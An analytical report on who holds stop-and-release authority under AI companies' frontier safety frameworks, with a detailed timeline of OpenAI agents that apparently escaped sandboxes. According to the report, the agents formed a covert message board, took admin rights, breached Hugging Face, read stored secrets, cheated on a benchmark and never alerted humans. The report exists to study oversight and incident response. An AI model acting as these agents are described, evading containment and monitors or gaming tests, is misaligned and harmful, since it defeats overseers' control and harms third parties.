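OpenAI's Preparedness team spent several years assessing whether models posed serious risks and working on ways to reduce them. The company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, according to an August Financial Times report summarised in AInauten's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*. Existing teams took over its work by subject, including biology and cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness. In July the company had also moved its safety organisation back into research, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left.

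Breaking up the team didn't change anyone's formal authority, because the Preparedness Framework gives the team no authority to make decisions. The Frontier Governance Framework, as published in May, lists a Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it, but this doesn't give that person authority to approve them.

The effect on real authority could be larger, because the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive both work from reports that other people write. AInauten suggests that safety staff inside the cybersecurity and biology teams may act faster than a separate group that reviews from outside. But it also warns that a separate team can more easily defend unwelcome findings against pressure to launch a product. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whom the safety staff now report to and whether that manager also has a launch date to meet.

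OpenAI has meanwhile described more points at which someone should review a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The move to internal deployment is a big step because it gives the model access to the internet, employees' Slack messages and the company's source code.

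The Safety Advisory Group may, but need not, examine decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The Japanese account names no official who can fail a model at a review. The chief executive's final say under Appendix B presumably still applies. The group does have the final say when staff disagree about whether OpenAI should publish an account of a safety incident, which any employee can propose.

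### Two tests of formal power

Before the current rules, a formal power to approve releases failed in practice. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before release. Late that year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied his account, then confirmed it. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of the test from an employee, not from Altman.

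The joint board had a formal veto over deployment, but Microsoft could run the model without waiting for the board's decision. Such a veto works only if the people who control the machines respect it and the people who hold it know that a deployment is coming. The present committee is closer to OpenAI than the joint board was to Microsoft, but it also needs to be told about deployments in time to act.

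On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the board's strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and the staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was reinstated within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. According to Fortune (2025), the episode drew wider attention to concerns that OpenAI had strayed from its mission.

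The directors did not dismiss Altman to stop a particular model. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors could not have relied on those processes to learn when a model was dangerous, and replacing the chief executive was one of the few remedies they had.

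The Foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors, so it could try to replace Altman if he defied the committee. An attempt to replace him in 2023 failed because most of the staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft. Holding back one model threatens employees and investors much less than removing Altman would, which may be why the committee met no resistance to its two delays. A halt of several months to OpenAI's largest training run would cost them far more than a delayed model, and the committee has not publicly ordered one.

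## Who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI?

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published new versions of their frameworks between April and June 2026. Only Meta identifies the officials who decide whether a dangerous model goes ahead. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function", and xAI doesn't say who decides. METR found that Microsoft's rules provide for halting both development and deployment, while Amazon's provide only for halting deployment.

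### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two tiers of capability threshold. A model at a "critical capability level" could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model at a "tracked capability level", a tier introduced in April, could cause significant but less severe harm. A model reaches one of the tracked levels when it is so stealthy and so aware of its situation that, without further protections, the company can't rule out a significant loss of human control.

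Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, because a model might otherwise cross that level between rounds of testing, before any alarm sounds. Suppose the alert threshold for cyberattacks is 12 out of 20 difficult hacking tasks, and a new model completes 13. Staff then estimate how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which will usually consist of extra protections. If they judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, they may raise the alert threshold instead, perhaps to 16.

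Raising the threshold may be right, since a test can turn out to be easier than its designers thought. But a team with a launch date would also prefer a higher threshold, so it matters who approves the response plan. Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, assigned approval to corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Version 3.1 doesn't specify who approves a response plan.

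Before releasing a model that has reached either tier, the governance function must determine that the remaining risk is acceptable. At a critical level, it must also consider a safety case, a reasoned argument that the protections have reduced the risk far enough. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph in which the company says it has "clearly defined" responsibilities and escalation procedures but doesn't describe them. A member of the research organisation GovAI noted in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that readers can't tell who could block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

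Other Google documents provide some of the missing detail. Google DeepMind (2025) said that its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures and works closely with an internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council. In its report on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that "approves model releases" and an AGI Futures Council that includes senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Launch Review forum is the most likely candidate for the unnamed governance function, but the framework doesn't mention it, and a forum that approves releases may have no say over a training run.

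Google DeepMind's rules are looser before a model's release. The full capability assessment is due before the first external release, so staff may already be using the model when it takes place. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to manage the risk from its own staff. For models that could speed up AI research or evade oversight, "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating research or building the company's security systems, also need approval.

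Further training depends on whether the company has protected the model's weights well enough against theft and tampering, not on any of these safeguards. If the weights were secure, evidence that a model was learning to deceive its overseers would not require anyone to stop training it. One of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions.

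### Meta's two officers

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published on 7 April 2026, gives the main decisions to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Testers first measure what a model can do without safeguards, and the two officers use the results to rate its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. Once Meta has added safeguards, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines if necessary. Then the Chief AI Officer or the director can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model for deployment.

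Elsewhere in the same document, Meta requires the Chief AI Officer to approve deployment. So the director's approval may not be enough, and the director doesn't appear to have a veto. Suppose the director wants another month of tests on a model that can plan network intrusions, but the Chief AI Officer is satisfied with the existing tests. The officer, who supervises the director and is responsible for the director's resources, can approve the model.

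Meta created the officer's post in June 2025, when it combined its AI businesses and projects into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta appointed Alexandr Wang, former chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, to the post. The officer probably has to answer for both Meta's progress in AI and the risks. Anthropic's chief executive has the same conflict, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve.

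Meta is developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. Every report will eventually reach the company's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director, apparently including complaints about those two officers. At Anthropic, by contrast, staff can take a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance, but the framework gives it no specific power to reverse a decision about a model.

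Meta counts use by its own staff as deployment, so the officers' authority covers internal use, although not every requirement applies to every form of deployment. At the critical level, their authority also covers further development.

The April version changed both the alarm and the response to it. Meta replaced its responses, "Stop" for a critical risk and "Do not release" for a high one, with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The company called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

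The claim of rigour has some basis. A model used to reach the upper risk levels only if it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Now it need only be able to "substantially contribute" to one, so the alarm should sound earlier. The response has also softened less than the new labels suggest, because Meta may continue developing a critical-risk model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. But under the old "Stop" label, halting was the expected outcome, and anyone who wanted to continue had to explain why. Meta now expects to continue, and the officers judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

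For cyberattacks, Meta's default is to stop, at least for deployment. Its testers start with simple hacking challenges and estimate the model's chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If that chance reaches 75% in any category of challenge, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and doesn't deploy it until harder tests are complete. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, or persuade the Chief AI Officer, to hold it back during those tests. A model that succeeds on only 13% of single tries can reach the threshold, because if the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%.

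### xAI's unnamed risk owners

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, still has the role of risk owner but doesn't name anyone who holds it. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) makes risk owners responsible for reducing the risks it has identified and for monitoring for critical incidents. It doesn't list them by name, office or type of risk, or specify what they can order.

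Warnings can come from tests, live monitoring, employees, users and public comments on the social network X. The framework doesn't specify which risk owner should receive each warning, or who hears about it next.

xAI promises to continue with a model's development, release or use only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. On paper this covers more than Google DeepMind's rule, because unacceptable risk would stop training as well as release. But xAI doesn't identify the person or body that makes the determination. Its promise to act on an emergency is also weak. If xAI determines that leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk", it "may" shut the system down temporarily.

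xAI's safety alarm has become harder to check. xAI (2025) outlined "quantitative thresholds" in its August framework and again in a December version written for California's law. The June 2026 version refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no figures for them, so an employee who thinks a test result should delay a launch has less to cite.

### The rules side by side

Of the five questions in the table, these companies' frameworks answer the one about overruling a decision least often.

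| Company | Who receives a warning? | Who recommends? | Who decides? | Who can overrule? | What does the rule cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, for reported breaches | Staff comment on draft Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No general power; board and Trust must approve some Risk Reports | Release, development and riskier internal use |
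| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Safety and Security Committee, for releases; the board | Release, development and internal use |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated | "Appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Release and some high-risk internal use; for training, only security |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer, Director of Alignment and Risk, internal governance function | Research and product teams review | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated | Release and internal use; training at the critical level |
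| xAI | Risk owners, not named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Development, release and use |

"Not stated" means that the framework doesn't identify who could overrule a decision. A chief executive or board can usually reverse a subordinate's decision, at Meta and Google as elsewhere. But a safety team that loses an argument over a launch can't learn from these three frameworks whom to approach next.

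### Microsoft, Amazon and the scores of twelve companies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that METR compared, including Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. In December 2025, the researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers supported each score with quotations and reasons.

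On governance, the researchers expected a framework to specify who does what and who verifies it. They looked at how the company makes decisions, who advises on and challenges those decisions, whether internal auditors are involved, and what the board oversees, as well as at risk culture and transparency.

Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers found it unclear who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored zero. Only Anthropic had documented a similar position, which means Microsoft and Amazon had not. Seven companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

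These scores measure what companies have published, not how they behave, and the researchers gave credit for making a commitment regardless of its quality. A company with clear internal rules and a vague public document would score badly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have replaced the frameworks the study assessed. Meta might now get some credit for its Director of Alignment and Risk. Anthropic's 34% was for its old policy, which still required it to halt in some cases.

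The Future of Life Institute published a newer comparison in July 2026, in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Microsoft and Amazon were not included. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Risk governance was one of four indicators behind these grades and was not graded separately, but several reviewers found binding authority and independent oversight weak across the published frameworks. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

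The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) described Meta's decision-making authority as "unclear". By July 2026 the institute could identify the two officers, so a company can fix this kind of gap within months. The institute's grade for xAI is less informative because it reflects the August 2025 framework, which xAI had already replaced.

The two comparisons agree that governance is weak, but they aren't fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although the institute's own panel decided the grades.

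### How much discretion does uncertainty justify?

The companies defend flexible wording by saying that nobody can yet measure these risks reliably. Google DeepMind argues that the science of risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. It adds that it can't always anticipate which protections a future model will need, and may choose them only when a model reaches a threshold. Meta calls evaluating AI models a "nascent science" and has no fixed set of tests for every model. xAI says it is difficult to foresee everything the public might do with its models.

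A good argument against rigid thresholds is that a company may set a numerical limit at the wrong level. If the limit is too low, the company will halt work on harmless models, and staff may start to treat the alarm as a nuisance. If it is too high, a dangerous model passes. Stelling and colleagues accept that leaving room for judgement may be pragmatic while the technical questions remain open.

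But uncertainty about a model is no reason to leave the decision-maker unnamed. The more a decision depends on judgement rather than a test score, the more it matters who makes it. The scoring study supports separating governance from uncertainty about models. The researchers calculated what a company would score by matching the best of the twelve on every criterion. In risk analysis, it would still reach only 28%, which suggests that the whole industry is struggling with a hard problem. In governance, it would reach 75%, against a median of 20%, so most of the missing governance practices already exist at some other AI company.

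Unless a company publishes who decides, outsiders can't check whether the right person made the decision, even if its staff know who that is. Google DeepMind claims to have defined responsibilities at every level, which would help when an alarm fires but wouldn't make that outside check possible. Enforcement is also harder. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues note, but it is hard to show that a company has bypassed an "appropriate governance function" that it never identified. A framework can name an office, as Meta's does, without naming the person who holds it, so reorganisations wouldn't quickly make the published answer out of date.

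Some of the discretion concerns competition more than uncertainty. When Google DeepMind assesses misuse risk, it may consider marginal risk, so a competitor's equally capable but less protected model can count in favour of a release. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind's framework requires no approval for such an argument beyond that of the usual governance function.

Uncertainty is an even weaker defence of xAI's emergency rule. By the time the rule applies, xAI has determined that the system is adding to a risk without justification, yet it still only "may" shut the system down. xAI could commit to acting on what it determines and still be free to judge the evidence. Meta's rule for cyberattacks goes further, because Meta waits even when it doesn't yet know whether the model is dangerous.

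## Why did early warnings not prevent the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI had three warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026. In late May a team saw models reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on 4 July the models' traffic knocked out an internal server. Staff noticed all three, but what they learned from the first two apparently never reached the leaders who dealt with the third. OpenAI restarted its tests four days before the breach without understanding what the models had been doing.

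Most of what the public knows about this sequence comes from a 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The times below are in UTC.

### How the models got out of bounds

OpenAI ran its models as agents, copies of a model that each work through a task with tools such as a command line. It intended most of them to work alone, each in a sandbox, a sealed virtual computer. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages. In May, agents discovered that they could leave each other notes on this server, and the notes grew into a message board. They also found ways to reach the internet through the server.

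The behaviour began in training and reappeared in ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The two models in the breach were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

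### Late May: a team sees the internet access

Agents wrote their first stray file to the package server on 20 April, and on 12 May one left a note asking for a missing file. On 26 May agents got onto the internet. Around the same time, "an internal team" at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and internet access the company had not allowed.

OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom it told. The technical report records no pause or security investigation at that point, and training continued. On 11 June the company began training a new, "highly persistent" model that could use the same server, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI talk at a security conference.

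The delay mattered because the models were still learning. The research model behind most of the breach trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting round missing or broken tools, and over one training run the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Stopping in May might therefore have kept the model from learning to look for other security holes, as well as closing this one.

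OpenAI's text establishes that a team saw the activity and that certain leaders didn't know about it in July. The team may have kept quiet, or it may have told a manager who did nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where he writes that the team decided not to halt the work or tell anyone higher up.

### 27 June: "not required"

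On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the server as an improvised message board and to move around the network. Both uses made the breach possible two weeks later.

The on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", and the run continued. They don't seem to have discovered the administrator rights, which the agents kept for another eight days.

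OpenAI doesn't say whom the on-call staff advised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they determined the run could continue, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they decided it could. If so, the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run that weekend, at least in practice. But they may only have made a recommendation to the researchers running the test, who then decided. Or perhaps nobody decided, and the run continued because nobody had ordered it to stop. In each case, the on-call staff had most of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because they were the ones who had looked at the evidence.

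### 4 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and took it down. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. WIRED points out that the company hasn't explained the gap. Responders found an account that the agents had created and signs that the agents had administrator control of the server.

This time OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system and blocked the flaw they had used. It also paused several evaluations, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety research group.

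The response treated the problem as a security flaw in one piece of software. Its leaders didn't know the message board existed, although the 27 June responders had identified it eight days earlier. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, later wrote that "we weren't aware" of the agents' secret messages at the time, WIRED reported. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

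OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and the first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 that day. At 00:06 agents were on the internet again, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents still had a shared server, some impossible tasks and the habits they had learned in training. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked WIRED why OpenAI hadn't watched the tests more closely if it had signs that agents were attacking the server.

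The third alarm led to a halt of about two days. The mistake was the decision to resume, and OpenAI hasn't named the person who made it.

### 8 to 17 July: the breach OpenAI did not see

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the new board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. On the morning of 11 July, agents extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from a single foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

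OpenAI's table of key events lists no alert from OpenAI for those days. A large share of the agents did stop simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them but couldn't identify it, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI ordered this because of the attack.

The agents could have raised the alarm themselves. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But when reviewers searched about 1,300 transcripts, they found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another concluded that it had no way to report what it had seen, and didn't look for one.

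Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### 19 to 29 July: shutting down in stages

At 12:03 on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents were now attacking. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

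Nobody had yet connected this activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked the company to cancel them. It had already replaced two while dealing with its own break-in. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

The shutdown then widened step by step:

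- On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut off most network access from its research sandboxes.
- By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and the company had locked away the weights.
- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of the models derived from it.
- On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had found only after the shutdown of 23 July.

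The last step shows a practical limit on stop authority. Staff had reported the stop order complete, but for up to six days it had not been applied to a version that wasn't on anyone's list.

### Which step failed?

The table sorts the events by whether each warning failed at detection, interpretation, escalation or action. Some entries are inferences, because OpenAI doesn't describe what individual staff knew or thought.

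| Event | Did OpenAI detect it? | Did staff understand it? | Did it reach the leaders handling incidents? | Did work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access and message board, late May | Yes, an internal team | Not stated | Apparently not | No |
| Network scanning, 27 June | Yes, a monitoring tool | Partly; they found the message board but not the administrator rights | Not the message board | No |
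| Server outage, 4–5 July | Yes, after a delay | As a compromised server, not as agents working together | Yes | Yes, for about two days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | No | No | No | No |
| Misused credentials, 19 July | Yes, a monitoring tool | Yes, by the next day | Yes | Yes, from 17:37 that day |

Only the breach itself went wholly undetected. Before that, the main failures were in interpreting and escalating the warnings. Different groups had different parts of the information, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have combined them until after 19 July.

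OpenAI's best-known remedy is to extend the software that monitors its models' written reasoning to research runs. The software had previously covered mainly internal coding. The company says this monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But a monitor had already caught a problem in June, and the people who responded let the run continue. A page on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently. OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to the most severe alerts.

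### Who could have stopped the runs?

OpenAI hasn't said who had the authority to stop a training run in May or the evaluation in June. The Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive the final say, which suits a launch with a planned date. But the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, when whoever is on call is likely to make the first decisions.

OpenAI's planned reforms suggest that the authority was unclear inside the company too. OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents", including the rights to pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve its return to service. It is also building tools that would let responders halt evaluations of a given type across the company. The on-call staff in June may therefore have lacked both a clear right to stop the run and a quick way to do it.

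According to the technical report, the governance process that reviewed the investigation and the repairs includes the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The report doesn't say whether either body heard about the message board in May or June, or approved the restart on 7 July.

WIRED also asked OpenAI why employees who knew about the message board hadn't told Stuckey and other executives, and a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, an earlier response had been possible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents and the messages they wrote to each other. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found significant gaps in monitoring and governance. None of the three identifies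 who could have ended the June run. Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI published none of its employees' reasoning comes closest to naming the missing evidence. The on-call staff's notes of 27 June might settle whether they thought the activity was harmless or thought that stopping it was someone else's decision.

The independent review can't fill this gap. OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, and the reviewers saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. Almost everything known about the May and June warnings therefore comes from OpenAI's own account.

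The review is much stronger on the attack itself. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. After their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which later proved to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. They said so in their draft, and OpenAI then supplied enough to cover more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. A bigger weakness is that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

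### Was the danger clear only in hindsight?

OpenAI accepts that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". The Next Web goes further in its headline, claiming that the signals could have prevented the breach.

Part of this defence is fair. Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so scanning during ExploitGym is less alarming than it would be elsewhere. OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate on some tasks, and the agents built the first message board with credentials the company had given them. Their eventual motive was also hard to guess. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out how to generate the test's answers within hours of finding each other in July. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had cheated,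 though OpenAI wasn't running that check. Someone who read the message board in June could reasonably have expected more cheating rather than an attack on another company.

Staff had enough evidence that containment had failed to alert the people in charge of security, even without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had forbidden the internet access that the team saw in May, so a boundary had already failed. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were communicating through a server meant for software packages and using it to move around the network. By 5 July they had evidence of administrator control. Only with hindsight could they have known where the agents would go next and how much harm they would do.

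Stopping the June run might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI halted evaluations in July, but agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. A June halt would probably have helped only if the company had used it to find out why the agents were communicating, and had connected the answer with what the other team saw in May. Making that connection required both teams' findings to reach the same person.

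### Similar cases at Anthropic and elsewhere

OpenAI's public account of its warnings may also be incomplete. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a swarm of the company's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, in events that closely paralleled those leading to the July breach. OpenAI confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters reported it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

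Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release tests. WIRED also names the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI's staff noticed the forbidden internet access at about the time it began, but the company needed nine days and Hugging Face's help to recognise that it was responsible for the break-in there. Axios and WIRED give no such dates for Anthropic's cases, and neither explains whether a monitor, an employee or the owner of a hacked system discovered them. If Anthropic found them only by reviewing old logs, nobody there had the chance to stop the agents while they were running.

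## Who can halt a running model in the first hours?

In the first hours after an alarm, the people on call, usually engineers, researchers and security staff, decide whether a model keeps running. A part-time board committee can't meet in minutes, and a chief executive needs a briefing before deciding. Companies therefore prepare incident response plans for how staff will assess a warning and contain the danger. OpenAI appears to have published more about its plan than other AI developers have, largely because of the Hugging Face breach.

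### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI outlines its internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May. A warning can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's support ticket, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it amounts to an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the appropriate teams. "Response teams" then investigate the problem's cause and extent and, if necessary, contain it. Later the company addresses the root cause and checks whether it must report the incident to a government.

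Suppose a hospital uses OpenAI's newest model as a software assistant and tells customer support on a Friday evening that the model has copied patient records to an outside server. A support worker passes the report on, someone rates it as severe, and a response team confirms it at nine o'clock. The obvious step is to cut off the model's access to tools for every customer until the team knows the cause. The outline doesn't name an office that can order this, or settle what happens if the product's managers object. The response teams' power to "take action to mitigate and contain" incidents may cover the order, and the full plan may assign that authority to someone.

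OpenAI also has a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents, and an AI agent breaking into a server could fall under either plan. OpenAI acknowledged in its August report on the breach that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit traditional safety or security categories. That may help explain why the responders in early July repaired a hacked server without asking what the agents were doing together.

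In the same report, OpenAI promises to centralise the response. It is adding a procedure for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, to its AI safety plan. The procedure will specify which teams must join a response and list behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under this procedure, the on-call staff who saw both behaviours on 27 June could still have advised continuing, but they would have had to pass the warning up. In August, OpenAI was still working out the details of the procedure.

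### The 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop activity by default when its most severe alerts fire. When its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

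Under this rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to continue the run, rather than a reason to stop it as they did on 27 June. If a security engineer thinks an alert is real and the researcher running the experiment thinks it's false, the teams haven't determined anything conclusively, so the run should pause without an executive having to break the tie.

The wording leaves some doubt about how firm the rule is. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the procedures call on teams to pause "immediately" when the time runs out. In OpenAI's own, softer wording, the teams are "expected" to pause and paged responders "have the option" to end an experiment. Because the rule applies to three teams rather than a particular person, each team might wait for the other two.

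OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern, but the pause can come later. If the system detects something at 02:00, the alert may arrive at 02:30 and the pause may come at 03:00. A fast agent can do a lot in that time. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's research systems read an average of about 86 stored secrets every half hour before responders began to stop them.

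The August monitoring requirement covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the model had tools and was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covered all use with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all its research use of frontier models, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and had set software to stop a job automatically if a model reached the internet. The table combines the August and November rules.

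| Warning | Response | Does a person have to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| A research model reaches the internet | Software stops the job and pages security staff | No |
| Likely violation of a critical security boundary | Safety, security and research teams pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Yes |
| Less severe concern | Security and research staff receive a notification, with a target of 30 minutes | Yes, with no stated deadline |
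| Severe alert during an evaluation, and nobody answers the page | Software ends the evaluation (planned in August) | No |

The other leading developers' frameworks appear to contain no comparable deadline for on-call staff. Even Meta's default to stop during hacking tests applies to deployment, not to a training run already under way. An outsider can't tell from these documents whether an engineer at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI could stop a training run overnight.

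### A failed stop on 20 September

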